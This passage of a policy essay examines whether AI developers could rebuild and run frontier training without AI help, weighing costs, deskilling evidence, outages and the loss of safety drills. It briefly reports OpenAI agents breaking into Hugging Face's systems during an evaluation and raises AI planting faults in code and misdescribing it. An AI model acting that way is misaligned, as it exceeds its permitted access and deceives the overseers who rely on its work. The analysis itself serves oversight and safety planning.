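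| No AI-built tools at all | Schedulers, monitors, automatic tests, data filters and much of the training code | Restore older versions that people wrote, or write new ones, and make them work together |

Banning only chat assistants would change little in 2026, because so much of the help now comes from agents. Banning agents as well would make the exercise a serious one. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could impose both bans in an afternoon by withdrawing access, and would learn how fast its engineers write and debug code by hand.

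Documentation is harder to exclude from the test because Larkfield would have to find out which pages AI had written, and many would turn out to be a mix of AI and human writing. A manager could also reasonably object that the manuals would still be available in any likely emergency. That is true in an outage, but if the company suspects its AI of planting faults in the code, it has just as much reason to distrust the AI's description of that code.

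Under the strictest rule, Larkfield might have very little left to work with. Anthropic would have to go back to about the beginning of 2025 to find a codebase to which Claude had contributed only a few per cent, and then adapt it to newer chips and data. Organisers would also have to decide whether to allow AI that is part of the method. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, both in evaluations and during training. If the rule excludes such graders, people must mark the answers or the team must train the model in a different way. Staff might spend months replacing tools before the test could begin.

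A developer has good reasons to stop at banning agents. A ban takes few resources, is easy to enforce and is likely to produce a result within days. It also suits a developer that is mainly preparing for an outage.

Reliance on AI-built tools can leave a component in the test plan while removing much of what it was meant to test. Suppose that Larkfield's test covers all six phases of development, including Run, and bans every agent. During the training run, an AI-built monitor raises the alarm when something looks wrong, and AI-built software moves the work off any machine that fails. The team passes, and Larkfield can truthfully report that unaided staff carried out a training run, although they did little of the monitoring or repair. The test did not show whether they could keep the run healthy without those tools, or fix the tools when they broke, and either may have been the hardest part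 for them.

The same rule also permits more AI-written code each year. If people wrote all of Larkfield's original code, but the codebase grows by half every year and AI writes 80% of the additions, then AI will have written about 27% of the code after one year, 44% after two and 56% after three, assuming nobody deletes anything. In the first year, a ban on agents leaves staff with tools that they or their colleagues wrote. Two years later, AI will have written nearly half the code in the tools that the same ban allows. This drift happens even if organisers never drop a component, and an auditor who compared the plans of successive tests would find no change.

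### Tasks that developers held back

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has come closest to observing the hardest tasks drop out of work done without AI. In early 2025 it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. In August 2025 it began a second study of how AI affects programmers' speed, this time with newer tools, and ran into problems that it describes in METR (2026).

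Fifty-seven developers, ten of them from the earlier study, supplied more than 800 tasks from their own projects. They described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, so by submitting a task they risked having to do it without AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to join the study at all. METR reports a significant increase in such refusals but gives no number, and its pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to the increase. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

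This distorted the result. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR believes the true saving was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those AI helped most. One participant described avoiding work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

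Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and four with AI, and two tasks that each take twenty hours by hand and two with AI. The whole set takes 80 hours by hand and 36 with AI, so working unaided is about 2.2 times as slow. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the totals are 40 hours and 32, and working unaided seems only 1.25 times as slow. In METR's study, this kind of selection made AI look less useful than it was, and in a reconstitution test it would make the staff look more capable without AI than they were.

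METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, and the developers who held tasks back had still agreed to do others without AI. Some press coverage went much further. *Coders are refusing to work without AI* (2026) reports that most developers won't work without AI any more, even on a limited number of tasks, but METR gives no such figure.

The participants were not employees, and they chose which tasks to submit. An employer could remove much of this selection by assigning the tasks. The selection would return if Larkfield asked each team to propose its own exercise, which would be natural when only the team knows its systems. The participants also had no obvious need to look competent. Many found the work tedious, which would be enough to keep tasks out of a test even at a company where nobody feared failing it. METR learned about the missing tasks by asking the participants,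 which readers of a test report can't do.

### Evidence of lost skill

People may dislike working without AI and still be able to do it. The evidence on whether they lose the ability comes from people in rather different situations.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. The participants knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They all completed short tasks with Trio, half with an AI assistant and half without, and then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for the other group, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants who had asked the assistant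 for explanations tended to score higher on the quiz than those who had let it write the code.

This study is good evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new. It covers a single short session, so it can't show that anyone loses a skill they already have. For an AI developer, the result applies most directly to recent recruits and to experienced staff who ask an agent to deal with unfamiliar AI-written code.

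A study of doctors comes closer to measuring the loss of an established skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

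A drop of six percentage points within months is worrying, but there was no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and the workload or mix of patients may have changed at the same time. The doctors were also using a particular skill, noticing something briefly visible on a screen. Watching the measurements from a training run for early signs of trouble may require a similar skill, but designing an experiment does not.

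Neither study tested expert AI researchers, tracked people over years of heavy use, or measured how quickly a lost skill comes back. The speed of recovery could matter a great deal, because a colonoscopy takes less than an hour, whereas staff rebuilding a model would have weeks to regain their skills. An engineer who wrote training code for five years and then stopped for one might recover most of the ability in a few days, while one who never learned would need much longer. In a long test, the number of people who once had the skill may therefore matter more than how much of it they have lost.

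Staff at the developers worry about this. Some of the people Anthropic interviewed feared losing the deeper skills they needed to write code and to judge Claude's. Selsam wrote that researchers were losing both "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research that models drive. These accounts are useful evidence of how the work feels, but people often overestimate or underestimate their own abilities, so only a test without AI could check whether the accounts are right.

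### Why short outages test little

Outages of AI coding services force people to work unaided, unplanned. So far they have mainly shown how quickly people notice. When Anthropic's services failed for about half an hour in September 2025, programmers joked online about "coding like cavemen", Ars Technica reported. The jokes show that many programmers had built their working day around the service, but not what anyone could do without it. No AI developer is known to have published a record of what its staff achieved during an outage.

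Staff can wait out half an hour without AI, and a serious fault is unlikely to occur in that time. Anthropic's outage in February 2026 lasted 35 minutes. If a cluster has a fault that needs expert repair twice a week on average, the chance of one occurring in a given 35 minutes is about 0.7%.

A longer interruption would give faults time to occur, but people usually have a substitute. A programmer whose usual assistant fails can turn to a competitor's, or to an older model, as Anthropic's users could during the June 2026 suspension. A public outage may not affect the developer's own staff, who could have separate access to the models.

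AI-built tools keep running during an outage, so even a week without any AI service would test only the ban on agents, not the stricter rules. A company that got through several outages comfortably could easily conclude that it had already shown it could manage without AI.

### Staff who have done it before

People built large models without AI only a few years ago. Anthropic says that in 2021–2023 its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, like people at any other technology company. Staff still wrote nearly all its code until early 2025. Many of those engineers presumably still work in the industry. Complete training code is also public. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, has released the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published nanochat, a compact program that covers the whole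 process of making a small chatbot. He said he wrote it almost entirely by hand because coding agents had not been much help.

This is a strong argument against the view that a developer would be helpless without AI. Larkfield's veterans could very probably train some kind of model, and they might do it quite soon if they started from public code.

Relying on veterans who worked without AI is a weaker answer when the company needs to continue its current work, because AI wrote much of the present system after 2024. The number of veterans will also fall, as it did at the Nevada nuclear test site, and AI companies compete hard for experienced people.

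Public code has a similar limit. Nanochat is small enough for one person to read and runs on a single machine, so it can keep people in practice at the basic steps. But AI has begun to take over the nanochat experiments too. Bodkin and colleagues cite a later project of Karpathy's, in which agents run nanochat training automatically, as an example of a research loop with no human review of the intermediate results. Published code also doesn't let staff practise keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks, because they need the chips to do that.

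## The cost of computing power

A frontier developer has enough chips to practise a large training run, but researchers and customers normally use them. Anyone planning a full reconstitution test has to ask colleagues to give up some of those chips, and the colleagues will want to know how much this would set back their own work.

### What a full-scale rebuild would cost

The rough price of a training run depends on four numbers: the arithmetic operations it takes, the operations a chip can do per second at top speed, the share of that speed chips reach in practice (their utilisation), and the hourly price of a chip.

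chip-hours = operations ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Suppose the run takes 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training since 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a utilisation of 38–43% on a cluster of up to 16,384 of these chips, so 40% is realistic. At that rate the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) assumes a rent of $2 an hour for similar chips, which would make the bill $139 million. At $3, about the rate behind Karpathy's cost estimate for nanochat in 2025, it would be $208 million. A cluster of 25,000 chips would take nearly four months to finish the run.

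Newer hardware changes the bill less than its speed suggests, because a chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much per hour leaves the total where it was. Less precise number formats can save more. Prices may meanwhile be rising, as Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discloses that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and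 Fable, could still have taken more, because the disclosure covers only "most" models. He used 3 × 10²⁶ as a working assumption for Fable 5.

| Operations | Example | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | A model well under Kaplan's figure | 21 million | $42 million | $63 million |
| 10²⁶ | The upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 69 million | $139 million | $208 million |
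| 3 × 10²⁶ | Nesov's assumption for Fable 5 | 208 million | $417 million | $625 million |

These totals are the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, cost around $200 million. It also estimates that newer reasoning techniques could have matched that model's performance with only $20 million of pre-training, so a team willing to rebuild a model from a generation ago could pay much less.

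### Costs outside the final run

The price of one successful training run excludes the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about 12% (uncertainty range 6% to 24%) of the computing power that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used for research and development in 2025, excluding its video models. Epoch AI considers this share similar to OpenAI's. If the same ratio held for a $139 million run, the whole effort would cost about $1.1 billion.

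A rebuilding test can skip most of those experiments because the archived code already shows which ideas worked. A continuation test needs new experiments, and organisers can spend almost any amount on them.

Slow repairs also add to the cost of a test, because chips cost money even when idle. At $2 an hour each, 25,000 chips cost $50,000 an hour. If a fault like the one that crashed Anthropic's training jobs stopped the whole cluster, the idle time would cost $100,000 over the two hours Claude needed and $2.4–3.6 million over the two to three days staff would have needed. The test costs more when staff are less able to work unaided, so a developer with good reason to run one may pay the most.

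Strict rules about AI-built tools could raise the cost further. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computing power. A team that goes back to human-written code from early 2025 would lose any improvements since then. If those improvements had cut the number of operations needed to a third, matching the current model without them would cost $417 million instead of $139 million. The organisers could accept a weaker model, but they would have to decide beforehand how weak a model could still pass.

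The test also displaces other work the chips could do. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, was growing much faster than supply, so a chip may be worth more to its owner than its rent. If the chips would otherwise have earned $4 an hour from customers, a test of 69 million chip-hours would cost the developer $278 million in lost revenue.

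Large developers could still afford the full test. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, so a $139 million test would have taken less than 3% of that. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) cites press reports that the company's operating loss was $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The pressure on planners is more likely to come from comparing the full test with its alternatives. Like Hubble's omitted optical test, the full test costs about as much as the thing it checks, and much cheaper versions can also end in a pass.

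### Failures that small runs seldom meet

Some problems appear mainly when thousands of chips work on one model for weeks. The figures here come from runs that developers described between 2022 and 2024, before coding agents did much of this work.

While training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The chips work in sync, so one failure can force the entire job to restart.

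If all 16,384 chips were in use throughout, there was about one interruption for every 51,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a machine with eight chips would run for about nine months between interruptions, a cluster of 1,024 for two days, and a cluster of 25,000 for two hours. If each restart took 30 minutes, the 1,024-chip cluster would lose a negligible 1% of its time, while the 25,000-chip cluster would lose a quarter. Recovery software that is adequate in a small test could therefore be inadequate for a large run.

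Problems with communication between chips are harder to notice. The chips constantly exchange partial results, so one that is slow but still working can hold up thousands of others without setting off an obvious alarm. Meta wrote tools that ranked the likely causes, and engineers then investigated the top few. If AI now maintains a developer's tools for this, a test that bans those tools would show whether staff can still find a slow chip by hand, but only if the cluster is large enough to make the search difficult.

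Training can also become unstable. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts its training data, and it should fall gradually. Chowdhery and colleagues at Google report in *PaLM* (2022) that the loss of their largest model suddenly jumped about 20 times, sometimes late in the run. Their smaller models had shown no such jumps. The engineers went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no jumps when the engineers trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the data alone was not the cause. Inspecting the data or training a smaller model would therefore not have predicted the jumps.

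Instability is less certain than hardware faults. Meta saw few such jumps with Llama 3 and never had to intervene to correct one, and DeepSeek reports no rollbacks for its V3 model. A team that repeats a well-tested recipe on the same kind of chip might see no instability. The risk is greater if the team has to change the recipe, for instance because it has replaced AI-built parts of the training code.

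Of Meta's 419 interruptions, only three needed substantial manual work, and software handled the rest. This automation helps keep large runs affordable, but it makes people's ability to do the manual work harder to test. Three such events in 54 days is about one per seven million chip-hours, so a team could watch a large cluster for several days without having to do any substantial manual work.

### Cheaper formats

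Open projects show what smaller models cost to train. Karpathy's nanochat trains a basic chatbot in about four hours on eight chips, for roughly $100. The Allen Institute for AI put the cost of its Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) at about $2.75 million, based on about 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour.

The table below applies Meta's 2024 interruption rates to tests of different sizes. The numbers are rough estimates because a newer cluster could be more or less reliable, and faults don't always rise in proportion to chip-hours.

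| Format | Computing cost | Interruptions to expect | Of these, needing substantial manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | None | None | None |
| Small chatbot, 8 chips for 4 hours | About $100 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Medium model, 1,024 chips for 56 days | $2.75 million | 27, one every two days | 0.2 |
| Stretch of a large run, 25,000 chips for 3 days | $3.6 million | 36, one every two hours | 0.25 |
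| Full run of 10²⁶ operations | $139 million | 1,370, one every two hours | 10 |

In a paper review, staff go through the plan and documents and explain what they would do. They may discover that an archive is missing or that only one person knows how to restore it. This review is worth doing first because it requires little more than staff time. But a staff member's explanation of how to rescue a training run is poor evidence that they could do it during a real failure in the middle of the night.

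Training a small model from scratch takes the team through every phase of the work, including the handovers between phases. A series of small runs can also help the team forecast how well a larger model should learn, because the loss falls predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). However, the forecast assumes that the larger run works, so it does not show whether the team could keep 25,000 chips running.

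A small run can also lead a team to choose the wrong methods. Davidson (2026) says in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some techniques help little or do harm in small runs and are worthwhile only in large ones. In one of his invented examples, a technique makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs four times as efficient. A team working without AI might sensibly leave such a technique out of a small rebuild and never learn whether they could get it to work.

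The choice of pass mark also matters. Pre-training loss ignores the later reinforcement learning, though it is tempting to use because it is a single number. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. A team could match that loss without being able to make the improvements that separated those models.

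Training a large model for three days costs slightly more than training the entire medium-sized model, and it exposes the team to different problems. Interruptions happen every two hours instead of every two days, and slow chips are much harder to find. If the three days are the start of the run, staff also have to get their own code working on the full cluster. But three days is too short to reveal problems that develop over weeks.

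Restarting from a checkpoint lets the team practise on a later part of the run for the same price per day. Larkfield could pick a checkpoint saved just before a real instability and not tell the team. Judging by Google's experience, it would have to use the same data in the same order, and even then the instability might not return. A restart also begins with a model that someone else has already built, which suits practice for an outage but would be of little use to a company that had lost trust in the model itself.

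Larkfield could combine the medium-sized model with the three-day stretch for $6.4 million, under 5% of the price of the full run. This would be a respectable test, but at Meta's fault rates the team would have only about a one in three chance of meeting a fault that needed substantial manual work. To get an even chance from a large run alone, Larkfield would need 25,000 chips for about eight days, at a cost of $10 million. A 90% chance would take 27 days and cost $33 million.

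Developers therefore have options between a toy model and a $139 million rebuild. Even so, each extra day of a large run costs $1.2 million and will probably pass without a serious fault. After a few tests without one, a manager could easily conclude that the extra days are a waste, even though their purpose is to allow time for rare faults to occur. This cost pressure would shorten the large run before eliminating it, and the plan could keep the heading "large-scale training" throughout.

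### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning and its later restrictions on Astra give some evidence of what happens when a developer interrupts its most valuable training. 第一财经's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度 包括将对最新部署模型的强化学习训练暂停两周* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suspended jobs in its research cluster in which frontier models might run code, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Some training resumed after the two weeks, but the largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, according to 刘.

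Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply at first, while teams adapted their work to the new environment. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of Astra's 59.2% fall.

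These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used only about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by roughly 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) says that "the compute moved rather than stopped". However, the baseline week was unusual because the July restrictions had already disrupted Astra research. The figures also cover only reinforcement learning, and they measure the number of chips in use, not the value of the work done on them.

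One could take this as a sign that a long test would cost less than the rental price of its chips. Researchers who lose access to one kind of work evidently find something else to do within about a week. If Larkfield has 100,000 chips and sets aside 25,000 for a test, its teams will presumably postpone their least promising experiments. The company then loses the least valuable quarter of its research, which may be worth much less than a quarter of the total value.

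But OpenAI's restrictions freed chips for other work, whereas a test would occupy them. Researchers quickly put the freed chips to use, which suggests that OpenAI had useful experiments waiting and little spare capacity. For a developer in that position, every chip used in a test delays an experiment that a colleague wanted to run. The evidence supports valuing the displaced research somewhat less, but not ignoring it.

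A test would interfere less with a developer's most valued work during a safety pause, when the developer is not allowed to use its chips for that work anyway. Larkfield could keep a plan ready and start a rebuild whenever a restriction left part of the cluster with only low-priority work. But the engineers best able to rebuild a model would probably be busy repairing whatever had caused the pause. OpenAI's teams spent those weeks tightening their systems.

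Outside limits on research could have a similar effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited figures for how they use their computing power and move much of it away from research that makes models more capable. The freed chips would suit a reconstitution test if auditors did not count the test as capabilities research. If they did, the test would have to compete for the smaller supply of chips left for that research.

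The pause also showed that OpenAI will make considerable sacrifices for safety. It delayed its largest planned run, and it now spends extra computing power on monitoring, equal to about 20% of the model use it monitors. But it did both after a serious incident, with a second warning from Astra soon afterwards. The organisers of a planned test would have to justify the expense without such an emergency, when everything seemed to be working.

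OpenAI's staff could still use AI during this period, and they used agents heavily in mid-August. The company had found that it could interrupt its most important training, but it had kept using agents for nearly everything else.

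## Competition and the shortage of time

A developer that can afford the computing power for a reconstitution test still has to find the time. The test takes skilled staff days or weeks while competitors keep working, and each new model changes the system that staff should be able to rebuild.

### How a release schedule changes a test

Releases now come close together. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had been scored on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark by September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC Prize's reasoning test by November. Anthropic went from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 by November. Progress between releases has also sped up. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October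 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research. The estimate may not hold for vaguer work, such as choosing what to study.

Suppose Larkfield releases a model every two months and plans a two-week test on 25,000 chips. Staff spend the weeks before a release evaluating the model and the weeks after it fixing problems customers report, which leaves only one week free for the test. At the fault rates Meta recorded in 2024, the team would have a 45% chance of meeting a fault that needs substantial manual work in 7 days, compared with 69% in 14.

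Managers will also want to excuse from the test the people a release depends on, who often also keep large training runs working. Their absence can make a test more demanding, which is why Google kept key experts out of its disaster exercises. But if nobody else can do their job, the organisers may drop that part of the test, and the records will show a staffing problem.

Postponing the test is the easiest change to make. TSB squeezed its testing to meet one deadline, but Larkfield has a deadline every two months, so a test postponed until after one release always falls before another. If the company has six possible slots a year and managers postpone the test nine times out of ten, there is a 53% chance that a whole year will pass without a test.

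OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for its safety reports. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. That is reasonable for a safety report, because the new model gets its own assessment. But if the same rule applied to a reconstitution test, a company that released a better model every three weeks could postpone the test forever.

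Test results also go out of date faster. If Larkfield tests its staff in January, it will have released about six more models by the following January, and AI will have written much of the code behind them. The staff may be as skilled as before, but the test measured how well they handled a system the company no longer uses.

### What two weeks would cost

How much of its lead a developer loses depends mainly on how many people stop using AI. Suppose Larkfield has 1,000 research staff and is 90 days ahead of its closest competitor. As a rough guide, assume progress is proportional to the staff and chips at work, and staff without AI make progress at half the usual speed. Half is plausible given METR's estimate, although METR compared two periods, not the same people with and without AI. The last row uses a quarter instead, because the median respondent in Anthropic's March 2026 poll reported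 producing four times as much with AI.

| Two-week test | Progress lost | Share of a 90-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people rebuild an older model on spare chips | 0.8 days | 1% |
| The same 60 people also take a quarter of the research chips | 4.1 days | 5% |
| All 1,000 continue their current work without AI, at half speed | 7 days | 8% |
| All 1,000 continue without AI, at a quarter of the speed | 10.5 days | 12% |

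A company with a three-month lead could bear any of these losses, but the seven-day loss would use up half of a two-week lead. The actual delay could also be longer than the average. If the 60 people include the only engineer who can finish a release, the whole release could slip by two weeks. The loss matters less if competitors run similar tests, because they lose a similar amount of time.

Anthropic has already used an argument about falling behind to change a much larger commitment. In the first version of its scaling policy, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections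 would set the pace". The company kept narrower commitments to delay its work, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, makes the same case in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He also writes that, under the old commitment, Anthropic would have had to slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed certain lines, and that he felt enormous pressure to declare that its models had not. He does not believe the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

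Karnofsky was worried about pauses that could last years, so his argument has little force against a test that takes a few days. However, a short test is also easy to skip or cut short without anyone noticing. A manager who does this usually doesn't have to explain it in public, as a company would if it abandoned a promise to pause.

### OpenAI's safety drills

Both OpenAI and Anthropic once promised to run exercises for emergencies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) provided for "safety drills" to practise responding to fast-moving emergencies and build "muscle memory". An internal Safety Advisory Group would call for the drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, and the Preparedness team would manage them. One purpose was to learn how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture", so OpenAI had anticipated that commercial pressure could distort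 its decisions in an emergency.

The commitment lasted 16 months. The tenth change listed in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is "Deprioritize safety drills". The company explained that it was turning to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work. Drills appear nowhere else in the document, and nowhere in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework. In the 2026 framework, OpenAI describes an incident response plan, with teams to investigate and contain incidents and a review afterwards if needed, but does not mention rehearsing it.

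Continuous red-teaming may well find more faults in a model's safeguards than an annual drill. But a drill also shows whether managers can reach each other, who has the authority to stop a training run, and whether anyone hesitates because a launch is due. Red-teaming tests those things only if the red team plans the attack to surprise staff too.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of any drill. At one a year, it should have held at least one before April 2025, though it may have done so privately. Even staff could find it hard to tell whether the company had kept its promises. In *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

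It is also unclear who would now run a drill at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but neither it nor the newspaper disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk.

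That same month, OpenAI faced a real emergency and paused some of its most important training for two weeks. It did this without any publicly known rehearsal, which is some evidence that the company could respond well enough without drills. But outsiders can't tell whether practice would have made the response faster, and staff had AI to help them throughout.

### Anthropic's readiness exercises

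Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) to develop procedures for three kinds of incident: pausing training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and severe weaknesses in a model already in use. It also wrote, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." It did not say how often it would run these exercises or promise to publish the results.

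By July 2026, Anthropic's policy no longer contained the promise. Its eight governance measures do not include readiness exercises. The policy requires the company to record differences between versions in a changelog, but no entry from February 2026 onward mentions the exercises. The February entry describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation. Anthropic probably removed the promise in that rewrite.

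Anthropic does not appear to have published a report on any such exercises, before or after the change, though it may still run them under an internal plan. The current policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments, but the reviewer has no reason to ask about an exercise the policy no longer requires.

None of the three scenarios required staff to work without AI, and neither did OpenAI's drills, so even a thorough exercise would not have been a reconstitution test. The exercises are relevant because, like such a test, they took staff time and no customer was waiting for the result. OpenAI dropped its drills from its published commitments within about two years of first promising them, and Anthropic dropped its exercises a little over two years after OpenAI's first promise.

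### Longer intervals between evaluations

Anthropic's original policy required it to carry out a full set of model evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished the latest set three days late, and doubled the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (Anthropic, 2026). Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, so that a test does not underestimate what it can do.

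Anthropic had found problems besides the three days, which alone would be a weak reason for such a large change. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. The company also said that the three-month schedule had led teams to test often rather than develop more comprehensive tests and better methods. A longer interval could plausibly have improved the tests.

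A fixed interval between tests covers more progress when progress speeds up. The 2025 policy guarded against this by requiring new tests after either six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. In an example in the 2026 policy, Anthropic assumes that a similar measure normally grows ninefold in a year, and 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles. At the normal rate, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. At the doubled rate, it takes 3.8 months, so the fourfold increase triggers the tests before the six months are up.

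The current policy relies more on a regular schedule and on Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and adds an extra analysis if it decides that a newly released model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Since July 2026, a report has been allowed to describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add recent changes at short notice. The information in a report can therefore be about seven months old by the time the next one appears.

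### A staff survey as evidence

The time available for a test matters less if nobody knows how to measure the result. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached either of its two thresholds for automated AI research by showing that the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. That method stops working once a model can do those tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the lower threshold was getting harder to rule out, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

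That month Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR reviewed this part of the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. Its earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to this kind of survey.

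A small survey can miss a large group of people even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether AI could do their job, and all 20 say no. At the usual 95% confidence level, the share of all its researchers who would say yes could still be as high as 14%. In a company with 1,000 researchers, that would be 140 people, and they might all work in the one area where automation had gone furthest.

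METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which made the evidence look more reassuring than it was. A single answer may not change the conclusion, but it matters more in a small survey. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A survey about full replacement alone would not detect this acceleration.

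METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed on the evidence in the original report alone, but after the model's release, METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody publicly reported that it had done so. Part of this better evidence came from tests of the model rather than opinions about it.

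METR recommended a larger survey with better framing and finer answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also published a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Anthropic later estimated the share of its research that AI leads. That estimate is closer to the evidence METR wanted because it draws on records of actual tasks.

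Anthropic's stated problem was that the question had become hard to measure, so the survey does not prove that the company was short of time. But a survey is quick, and a developer could easily use one in place of a reconstitution test. Larkfield could ask its engineers on a Friday whether they could rebuild the current model by hand, and report on Monday that most of them thought they could.

### The case for faster methods

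In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gives a good reason for changing how developers test. It says it can now improve models with less training than before and therefore releases them more often. It argues that this requires "scalable evaluations", automated tests that it can run on every model the framework covers, and "periodic deeper dives" to check that these tests are still reliable. The deeper dives can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

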